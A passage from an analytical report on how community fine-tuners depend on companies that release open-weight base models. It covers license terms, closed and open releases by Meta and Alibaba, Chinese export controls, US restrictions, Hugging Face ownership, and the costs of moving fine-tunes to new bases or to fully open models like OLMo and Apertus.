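The gains are largest where the old policies were vague. A church that fine-tunes Gemma 4 doesn't have to wonder whether Google would consider its teaching on homosexuality hateful. A fine-tuner can also change the refusals a company trained into its model without breaking a license rule against circumventing safeguards. These changes matter most to institutions that ask lawyers before publishing. Such institutions may be better placed than anonymous volunteers to write good examples of what a community believes.

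A permissive license can also draw fine-tuners toward one family of base models. If Apache 2.0 helped Qwen replace Llama and Mistral as the usual starting point, it gave each fine-tuner more freedom but also made the ecosystem more dependent on Alibaba's pretraining. More people might publish models with distinctive opinions, but those models would share more of their defaults on other subjects.

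Researchers could test the effect of Google's license change by comparing how many derivatives of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 have a stated religious, political or cultural aim, counting each over the same number of months after release. They would need a comparison family that kept its license, because a newer model might attract more of these projects by being better at the languages involved.

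## What happens to fine-tuners when a company stops releasing bases

A permissive license lets fine-tuners keep using a model they have downloaded, but it doesn't oblige the company to release another one. Meta and Alibaba have both kept recent flagship models closed, and the Chinese and American governments are also considering restrictions. The table lists five ways the supply of base models can fail.

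| What stops | What fine-tuners keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| All new weights from a company | Every model they have downloaded | Current knowledge, newer skills and, eventually, software support |
| New large models | New small and mid-sized models | A strong model to distill from on their own computers |
| New base checkpoints | New instruct models | A starting point without the company's post-training |
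| Hosting on a major site | Local copies and copies on other sites | An easy way for others to find the model |
| Legal permission | The files | Hosting companies, institutional users and perhaps later releases |

### How a frozen base ages

Downloaded weights don't wear out, and a company has no practical way to recall them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

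A base model that is no longer updated still becomes outdated. Llama 3.1's training text, for example, ends in December 2023. A derivative made for Italian lawyers lacks any statutes passed after its base's cutoff unless the fine-tuner adds them. Continued pretraining can add newer text, but it is cheaper to look up current documents when a user asks a question, as Magisterium AI does with Church teaching.

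Skills are harder to add after pretraining. Newer bases have usually been trained on more code, mathematics and worked reasoning, and a fine-tuner with a few thousand examples can't reproduce that. Software support may also weaken, because the programs that run models often need separate code for each architecture, and developers have little reason to maintain code for a model that few people use.

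The opinions trained into a model become outdated more slowly than its skills. A Catholic model's answers on euthanasia don't become obsolete when a newer model writes better code, but its users may still switch if the newer model is more useful to them in other ways.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models suggest roughly how far fine-tuners would fall behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* puts the lag at about six months. If every company stopped releasing weights and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the gap would grow to between 15 and 18 months after a year.

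If only one company stopped, fine-tuners who moved to an equally good rival would lose nothing by this measure. Those who kept using its last base would be about a year behind the newest open models after 12 months. Both estimates are for the strongest open models, so they are less informative about the small ones that volunteers adapt.

The cost of moving to a new base depends on how the old one was adapted. A volunteer with a few thousand examples can fine-tune a new base for a few dollars. A project like LatamGPT would have to repeat continued pretraining, which costs roughly $370,000. LoRA adapters won't work on a new base, because their matrices fit only the one they were trained on. AI Singapore has built SEA-LION on bases from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia in turn, so even a large regional project can switch if it has the money.

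Switching to a new base also changes the views a model expresses on subjects the fine-tuner never considered. The fine-tuner can reuse the same training examples, but on subjects they don't cover, the model will keep the new base's defaults.

### What fine-tuners did when Llama aged

The nearest thing to a precedent is Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025, which included no successor to the popular 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller of the two models released has 109 billion parameters, far too many for most volunteers to fine-tune.

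Many people kept running Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for nearly two years after its release, while most new fine-tuning moved to Qwen. This move began before Llama 4, so Meta's choice of sizes wasn't the only cause.

Fine-tuners therefore had enough bases, but they depended more on one remaining supplier. They would be in a weaker position if that supplier stopped releasing bases too.

### Release decisions at Meta and Alibaba

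In April 2026, Meta followed Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark. In August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Alibaba has switched between closed and open releases more often.

| Date | Alibaba model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
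| Late 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Open |

On August 3, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max as an online service and promised to release the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). It kept that promise. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters like Qwen3.8-Max, but withheld the weights. Qwen3.8-Max is the only Max model whose weights Alibaba has released, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights with earlier Qwen flagships.

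Money is the most obvious reason for closing the largest models. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, written after the launch of Qwen3.6-Plus, argues that Chinese developers have far less capital than their American rivals and need paying customers. It estimates that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praises open source in policy documents but, according to ChinaTalk, hasn't followed up with subsidies for open models.

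Security may be another reason. In Bloomberg, Ding and Anderson connect the recent releases of Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI with a government proposal to restrict exports of AI technology. All three companies reduced their newest models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. But Alibaba closed Qwen3-Max a year before the proposal, so the proposal can't explain the whole pattern.

Few volunteers could have fine-tuned Qwen4-Max even with the weights. At 16 bits per weight, its 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 60 H100 chips. At 4 bits, they would still fill 15. A model like Qwen4-35B-A3B is much closer to what the community can use. Going by its name, it has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and at 4 bits its weights would take up about 17.5 gigabytes.

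The closed flagship is a greater loss as a teacher for smaller models. On-policy distillation, which AI Singapore used for SEA-LION v4.8, needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens in the student's answers. Anyone who runs open weights can read those probabilities directly, but online services often return only text, and their terms may forbid customers to train other models on it. Companies can still distill their own flagships into smaller models, so an open 35-billion-parameter model may have some of the closed model's skills, but the company chooses which ones to pass on.

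### Instruct models without a base

A company can publish a model's weights and still withhold the base version, which is the model as it came out of pretraining. Alibaba released base checkpoints for the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and for a 30-billion-parameter model, but only post-trained versions of the 32-billion and 235-billion models. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in post-trained form. Moonshot AI published both base and instruct versions of Kimi K2.

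A promise of "open weights" doesn't necessarily include a base model. Alibaba's August announcement, as Zhang reports it, promised weights for Qwen3.8-Max without mentioning a base version. Fine-tuners have to check the files for each model size to see whether a base version is included.

A missing base model may matter little to someone who wants to change a model's opinions with SFT, because Liu and colleagues got nearly the same results from base and instruct versions.

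Regional projects and researchers lose more when base models are no longer released. If a regional project continues pretraining an instruct model on raw text, it can weaken the model's trained behavior and then has to repair it without the company's post-training data. Researchers need both the base and instruct versions to tell whether an opinion came from pretraining. Training an instruct model to continue ordinary text again may make it write like a base model, but it doesn't restore the original weights.

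Even a true base may already behave somewhat like an assistant. Developers can add instructions and answers to the last part of pretraining, as AI Singapore did on a large scale for SEA-LION v4.8. A fine-tuner who wants to avoid a company's post-training should therefore check how the company trained the base.

### China's draft export controls

China could soon require developers to get approval before they publish some model weights. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three of them are in AI, according to Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), and the ministries invited comments until November 15.

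The proposal would restrict the core technology of large models, which means that exporters would need a license. Core technology includes weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture designs. ChinaTalk (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model under the rule:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations,
- at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- "global leading capability", which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten on public rankings.

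No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a 27-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold only after training on about 600 trillion tokens, some 40 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

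The second threshold already affects the largest models. ChinaTalk names four entries in Epoch AI's data above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The last two appear to be the same model, since Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion for each token. Alibaba also plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

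The ranking test is the least predictable and could cover models that volunteers use. The draft does not specify who would rank the models, and the possible measures include specialized skills, training efficiency and worldwide use. Zhang reports that in early August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter came from Chinese companies. If regulators accepted that ranking, all eight might count as world-leading, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

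A separate restriction covers models that companies offer as services after training them on what Chinese law calls "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, describes exceptions for data that anyone can lawfully obtain and for amounts up to 0.1 percent under further conditions. The restriction has no minimum model size. Fine-tuners outside China couldn't easily tell whether it applied to a base, because companies keep their training data private.

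### Why open releases may still get through

China's draft AI export controls exclude AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 should therefore stay available, even though both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Shivam (2026) likewise concludes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that developers wouldn't automatically have to stop using models they have downloaded.

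A new model isn't public until its developer publishes it, so the exclusion doesn't help with the first release. For first releases, the ministry proposes automatic licensing. In a Q&A reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it promises that companies open-sourcing AI technology would generally get clearance as soon as they file.

If the final rules keep this promise, developers would have to file paperwork before publishing weights but would not wait long for approval. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted by Shivam, says it is unclear what the process would mean in practice. A government that automatically approves releases could also stop doing so for a particular company or model. The export rules do not currently give officials that chance to block a developer in China from publishing weights.

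Under the draft, a company could offer a restricted model abroad through an API, website or app without an export license, but installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. This difference gives Chinese companies another reason to sell access to their largest models and withhold the weights, which fine-tuners need to make derivatives they can control.

Since October 16, exporters have had to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license its use there. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cites permission to use model weights as an example of such licensing. Publishing weights under Apache 2.0 also lets people abroad use them, but according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it remains unsettled which activities companies must register. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract,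 which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Registration gives the ministry information but is not an export license.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, describes the changes to the catalog as proposed. Until the ministries publish a final version, companies have an incentive to release large models early or keep new ones just below 2 trillion parameters.

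### American measures against Chinese models

The United States could also reduce the supply by discouraging Americans from using or hosting Chinese weights. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarized an Axios report on the options under discussion. These included sanctions on Chinese developers, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability.

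None of these had amounted to a general ban by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Zhou expected narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases. In June, the Defense Department had already added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026).

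Warnings and liability would affect fine-tuners unequally. A hobbyist running Qwen on a laptop might notice nothing, while a public university or hospital might have to avoid every Qwen derivative, even one that local people had carefully trained, because its lawyers wouldn't accept the risk. If cloud companies withdrew, small groups would also lose the rented computers they use to run models too large for their own hardware.

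Washington also restricts the chips that Chinese companies need to train new bases. A rule issued on November 16 limits their access to advanced American chips in data centers outside China, as The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports. The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba is a large online retailer, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers the systems it uses to train Qwen.

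Fewer chips could mean fewer or later base models, but could also make open releases more attractive. Ma Jihua, an analyst quoted by Zhang, argues that chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build efficient models that others can run themselves, and to release them openly to attract developers. The state-run Global Times, which published Zhang's article, has reason to present the restrictions as a failure, but most fine-tuners do need small, efficient models.

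### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Most fine-tuners find their bases on Hugging Face, so the site's owner could affect the supply of bases without training a model. Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

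The deal hasn't closed. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date. On November 24, *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026) still listed the Justice Department's review among the investigations facing the company.

Nvidia has good reasons to keep the site open. It sells the chips on which people train and run models, so it gains when more organizations run their own. In July it also joined Microsoft, Meta and other companies in urging the government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. But Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models and could favor them in search results or promotion without removing competitors' models, though nothing so far indicates that it plans to.

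A government order is a more plausible cause of a large removal than Nvidia's commercial interests. Hugging Face is an American company, so it has to follow American law whoever owns it. If it had to remove Qwen, full fine-tunes stored elsewhere would still work because they contain all the weights. The 94,320 Qwen adapters that Hugging Face lists would be useless to anyone without a copy of the right parent model. Alibaba's ModelScope and private archives could supply a copy, but some adapters need an exact version that might be hard to identify if its original page disappeared.

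### The cases for alarm and calm

On the pessimistic view, having several independent suppliers protects fine-tuners only if they don't all stop releasing base models for the same reason. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai compete with one another, but they draw on the same limited pool of Chinese investment and would come under the same export rules. American restrictions could affect all four at once.

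Recent events give this view some support. According to ChinaTalk, Z.ai kept GLM-5-Turbo closed around the same time that Alibaba closed Qwen3.6-Plus. ChinaTalk also expects small open models to help companies attract foreign customers, but not to bring in enough money to cover the cost of training large models. If so, companies may release small models only while they are useful as advertising.

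Z.ai and Alibaba both returned to open releases, however. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August with open weights, and Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and later of a mid-sized Qwen4 model. Thorbecke had predicted this mix of open and closed releases after Alibaba turned toward closed models in the spring. She said the real test would be DeepSeek's next model, and DeepSeek has since released its V4 models with open weights.

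Companies also gain when others build on their models. Developers learn a model family's tools, find its faults and create products that may later need the paid version. Thorbecke describes one case in which the American coding company Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 partly on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A company that stops releasing bases risks losing these benefits to a competitor, as Meta lost most new fine-tuning to Alibaba.

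Suppliers outside China reduce the shared political risk. Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Nvidia have released permissively licensed models or other open weights. Shivam reports that Nvidia also formed a coalition in March 2026 with Mistral, the Indian company Sarvam and others to develop open models. Such cooperation makes supply more secure, but it may leave fewer independent bases if members adapt a shared one instead of training their own.

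Most volunteers probably have little reason to worry about the next year or two. The models they can afford to adapt are far below the draft's size limits, several companies still publish them, and moving a small dataset to another base is cheap. Large regional projects have more reason to worry because each move costs them hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they often depend on institutions that must follow sanctions and procurement rules.

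Fine-tuners are more at risk of losing a variety of viewpoints than of losing access to capable models. If American rules drove institutions away from Qwen and DeepSeek, fine-tuners could replace most of the lost skills with Gemma, gpt-oss or Mistral. But wherever they did not train a model's behavior themselves, they would inherit the defaults of a smaller group of Western companies, and coding and reasoning benchmarks would not measure that change.

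## How fine-tuners can depend less on one company

Fine-tuners can make it easier to switch away from a company's base models, though they can't make the company keep releasing them. They can keep their training data ready for a new base, publish on several bases at once, start from a base whose developer discloses everything, or copy behavior from a model in one family to a model in another. These steps do more to secure the supply of models than to widen the range of views.

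### Moving a recipe to a new base

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, but its training examples are ordinary text. A group that keeps its examples, test questions and training scripts can recreate its model on a different base.

| Part of the project | What a new base requires |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Nothing, since the text carries over |
| Chat format | Converting the examples to the markers the new model expects |
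| Tokenizer | Splitting the text again, which is automatic, and retraining any tokens the group had added |
| Adapter or tuned weights | Training again from the beginning |
| Learning rate and data mix | A few trial runs |
| Test questions | Running them again and reading the answers |

In the medical project *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) assembled 601,519 examples, about 150 million tokens in all, and fine-tuned six models from four families on them, keeping each model's own chat format.

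One pass over 150 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed and price used for the Hermes run, that would take 14 GPU-hours and cost $42. Trying four learning rates would cost about $170 in total.

Checking a fine-tuned model takes more work than training it. A volunteer would need about 17 hours to read 500 answers at two minutes each. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a Qwen model as a judge to make 12,602 comparisons for each pair of models, which would be impractical by hand. But the judge was worse than clinicians at distinguishing between answers on harmlessness and fairness. A religious or political group has even more reason to read the answers itself, because what it cares about most is a matter of judgment.

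The same data mix may not suit every base model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues added the same 10 percent share of general instruction data for all six models, and some still became worse at following instructions. They suggest adjusting that share for each base model.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem across 10 datasets and a dozen base models. Two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another. The best predictor of improvement was low perplexity, meaning that the base model could already predict the training text fairly well. Examples generated by Qwen may therefore work better for fine-tuning Qwen than OLMo, although the study didn't test this.

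### Publishing the same fine-tune on several bases

A group that has prepared its data for one base model has to do little more than train and check each new version to add others. Users who can't run a Chinese model, or whose lawyers dislike Google's older terms, can then pick another version. For example, the Meditron model built on Gemma inherits Google's license, while those built on OLMo and Apertus have permissive licenses.

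The table gives each model's average score on five medical tests before and after fine-tuning.

| Base | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 47.2 | 53.8 | 6.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 48.3 | 53.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5 | 58.6 | 1.1 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 50.7 | 51.4 | 0.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 31.9 | 42.7 | 10.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 35.6 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

The paper gives the original OLMo an average of 51.5, but its five listed scores average 48.3, which is the figure used here.

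Every model improved with medical fine-tuning, and the gap between the best and worst narrowed from 25.6 points to 16. The weaker models gained most, partly because of one test, PubMedQA. Apertus 8B's score on it rose from 37.6 to 75.6, which accounts for about 60 percent of that model's average gain. But Gemma without any medical training still beat every fine-tuned version of the other bases. A group that publishes on several bases will therefore offer some users a noticeably weaker model.

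Medical scores don't show whether the versions differ in outlook. Harada and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by comparing the probabilities that 757 fine-tuned models assigned to text from 13 sets of test questions. When they mapped the models, those with the same base formed tight clusters, while those with the same training data were scattered. This is partly unsurprising, since most of the models had trained on only 1,000 examples and the probabilities depend heavily on pretraining. The tests also covered subjects such as mathematics and coding, not values.

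Still, these results agree with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who swapped fine-tuning datasets between models and found that cognitive biases followed the base model more than the fine-tuning data. Two versions of a Catholic assistant built on different base models could give the same answer about euthanasia but different advice about a family quarrel.

The group that made the versions can use that difference by asking them all the same questions on subjects its examples don't cover. If the answers differ, at least one version is probably showing its base's defaults, and the group can decide whether to write new examples. Matching answers are harder to interpret because the bases may share a default.

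### Fully open bases and what they cost

A fully open base model comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as its weights. The two best-known current families are OLMo, from the American nonprofit Ai2, and Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing center. OLMo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the main Apertus models have 8 or 70 billion.

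*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour. The work used 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, including 47 days of pretraining. At $2.95 an hour, the total would be about $4.1 million. Neither figure includes salaries or the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe.

Keeping such a project going costs much more. According to Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page, the U.S. National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded the institute a combined $152 million in 2025 to build fully open models and the infrastructure for them. Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources for AI, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Fine-tuners who switch to these base models depend on public budgets instead of a company's strategy,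 though Ai2's models also depend partly on Nvidia.

The next table compares base models of similar size, using Ai2's own tests.

| Skill | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.7 | 29.2 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 19.0 | 46.1 | 21.2 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.4 | 66.3 | 78.8 | 69.0 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 78.2 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 76.1 |
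| Reading and general questions | 72.5 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 73.1 |

OLMo 3 is well behind Qwen in mathematics and coding but about level with it on reading and general questions. It beats Llama 3.1 in mathematics and coding, and volunteers built on Llama happily for years. The gap with Qwen may matter little for an assistant that discusses ethics or local history.

Both open families are aging, though. These scores are for the first version of Apertus, and Alibaba has released several newer generations of Qwen since Qwen3. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, improved the model's reasoning, but a Swiss company quoted by Swissinfo says it still trails other open-weight models on multi-step tasks. The developers plan version 2.0 for 2027. Ai2 released new software for training large models in October 2026, but its announcements from August to November include no new OLMo base model.

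Few people have adopted either family so far. Lambert and Brand count 14.8 million downloads of Ai2's models from August 2025 to late March 2026. Qwen had 153.6 million in February 2026 alone. Lambert and Brand give no separate figure for OLMo derivatives. Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that he knew of more than a hundred derivatives. There may be others, but Qwen was gaining more derivatives than that every day.

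Those who do choose Apertus often have a specific reason. The canton of Ticino is switching to it to translate administrative documents, some of them sensitive. AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data the model was trained on.

### What earlier checkpoints let a community change

OLMo 3 lets a community change earlier stages of training, whereas a model released only as finished weights can only be trained further. Ai2 published every intermediate checkpoint and the text for all three stages of base training. The first stage, pretraining, covers 5.9 trillion tokens. The second, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text, mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. The third trains the model to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version.

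Ettinger and colleagues trained that model at 7,700 tokens per second on each chip. We can use that speed to estimate the cost of starting again from different points, assuming the speed stays the same and the price is $2.95 an hour.

| Where the community takes over | Tokens left to train | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 6.1 trillion | 219,000 | $650,000 |
| Halfway through pretraining | 3.1 trillion | 112,000 | $330,000 |
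| Before midtraining | 150 billion | 5,400 | $16,000 |
| Before the long-document stage | 50 billion | 1,800 | $5,300 |

Taking over before midtraining looks like the best value. For about $16,000 plus the cost of post-training, a university could replace some of Ai2's midtraining data with its own and leave out the instructions and worked reasoning, which push the base model toward behaving like an assistant even before post-training. Ai2 also provides a 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining data, so a trial run would cost only about $1,100.

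Starting from an earlier checkpoint has technical advantages too. The model's learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of pretraining. A developer who resumes partway through can continue at the higher rate and avoid the damage caused by raising it again in a finished model. Because the original training text is available, the developer can also replay it exactly instead of guessing at a substitute.

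Published training data helps even groups that never retrain a base model. A Yoruba or Catholic group can search OLMo's training text to see how much of it concerns them and who wrote it. It can also search the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text from which Ai2 drew the pretraining mix, to find out whether Ai2 had relevant text that it didn't use.

Some developers also publish checkpoints from post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists five for Apertus 1.5 8B: the base, then one each after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. The Swiss AI Initiative, which runs the project, says it has also documented its alignment principles. A community that disagrees with those principles could write its own and start from the checkpoint before the final stage. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues similarly built on the SFT version of OLMo 2, which had not gone through DPO.

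### Copying behavior from one family to another

Distillation is most useful when a group likes a model but doesn't have its training data. The group gives the old model a large set of prompts, collects its answers and uses them for SFT on a new base. Because only text passes between the models, they can have different tokenizers and architectures. The on-policy method that AI Singapore used is harder to apply across model families because it works most simply when the two models share a vocabulary.

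A model's license can still apply when its output is used to train another model, as it does under the terms for Llama 4 and the older Gemma models. A fine-tuner who wants to switch from either family would do better to train the new base model on the original dataset, provided that it doesn't contain the old model family's answers.

A new model trained on a fine-tuned model's answers can also pick up the old base model's defaults. If a Catholic derivative of Qwen is asked about every kind of subject, most of its answers will reflect Qwen's training, and the new model will learn from those along with the Catholic ones. Limiting the prompts to subjects the community has worked on reduces this problem, though a teacher model can still pass on some habits through unrelated answers.

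Even the Meditron project, which set out to be fully open, relies on a corporate model as a teacher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated about 64 percent of the project's training examples, and OpenAI hasn't released that model's training data. When a question had a known answer, the researchers had the model try up to eight times until it answered correctly. Four physicians reviewed the prompts and three sample question-and-answer pairs for each. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that a single teacher brings its own biases in style and reasoning, and they suggest using teachers with fully open data in future.

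Questions of value have no answer key, so a community can't automatically check a teacher model's answers to them. Its members have to read and correct those answers or write their own.

### Whether another base adds another viewpoint

Skeptics can object that these steps don't produce much pluralism. Replacing Qwen with Gemma or OLMo protects a project if Alibaba stops releasing models, but users may get much the same outlook. Ettinger and colleagues say that most of OLMo 3's pretraining data comes from types of sources that other open recipes also use, such as web pages, code and academic papers. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models from several companies and found that they leaned the same way on traditional and secular values.

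Apertus is a partial exception. According to Swissinfo, its training text covers over 1,800 languages, and only about 60 percent of it is English. Its developers also excluded sites that had opted out of AI training. Both choices could change which opinions the model learned, but text in more languages doesn't necessarily contain more local opinion, and excluding sites could narrow the range of opinions as easily as widen it.

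The objection is therefore strong against swapping one finished base model for another. Base models have different defaults, but no community chose them, and a Yoruba group gains little by replacing a Chinese company's defaults with a Swiss university's.

It is weaker against retraining from an earlier checkpoint, where the community chooses the text, though finding enough text is difficult. Ten percent of OLMo's midtraining stage would be 10 billion tokens, more than twice the Basque corpus that HiTZ used. A smaller community would have to repeat its texts several times or make them a smaller share of the training data, and nobody yet knows how much is enough to change a model's outlook on subjects the texts don't discuss.
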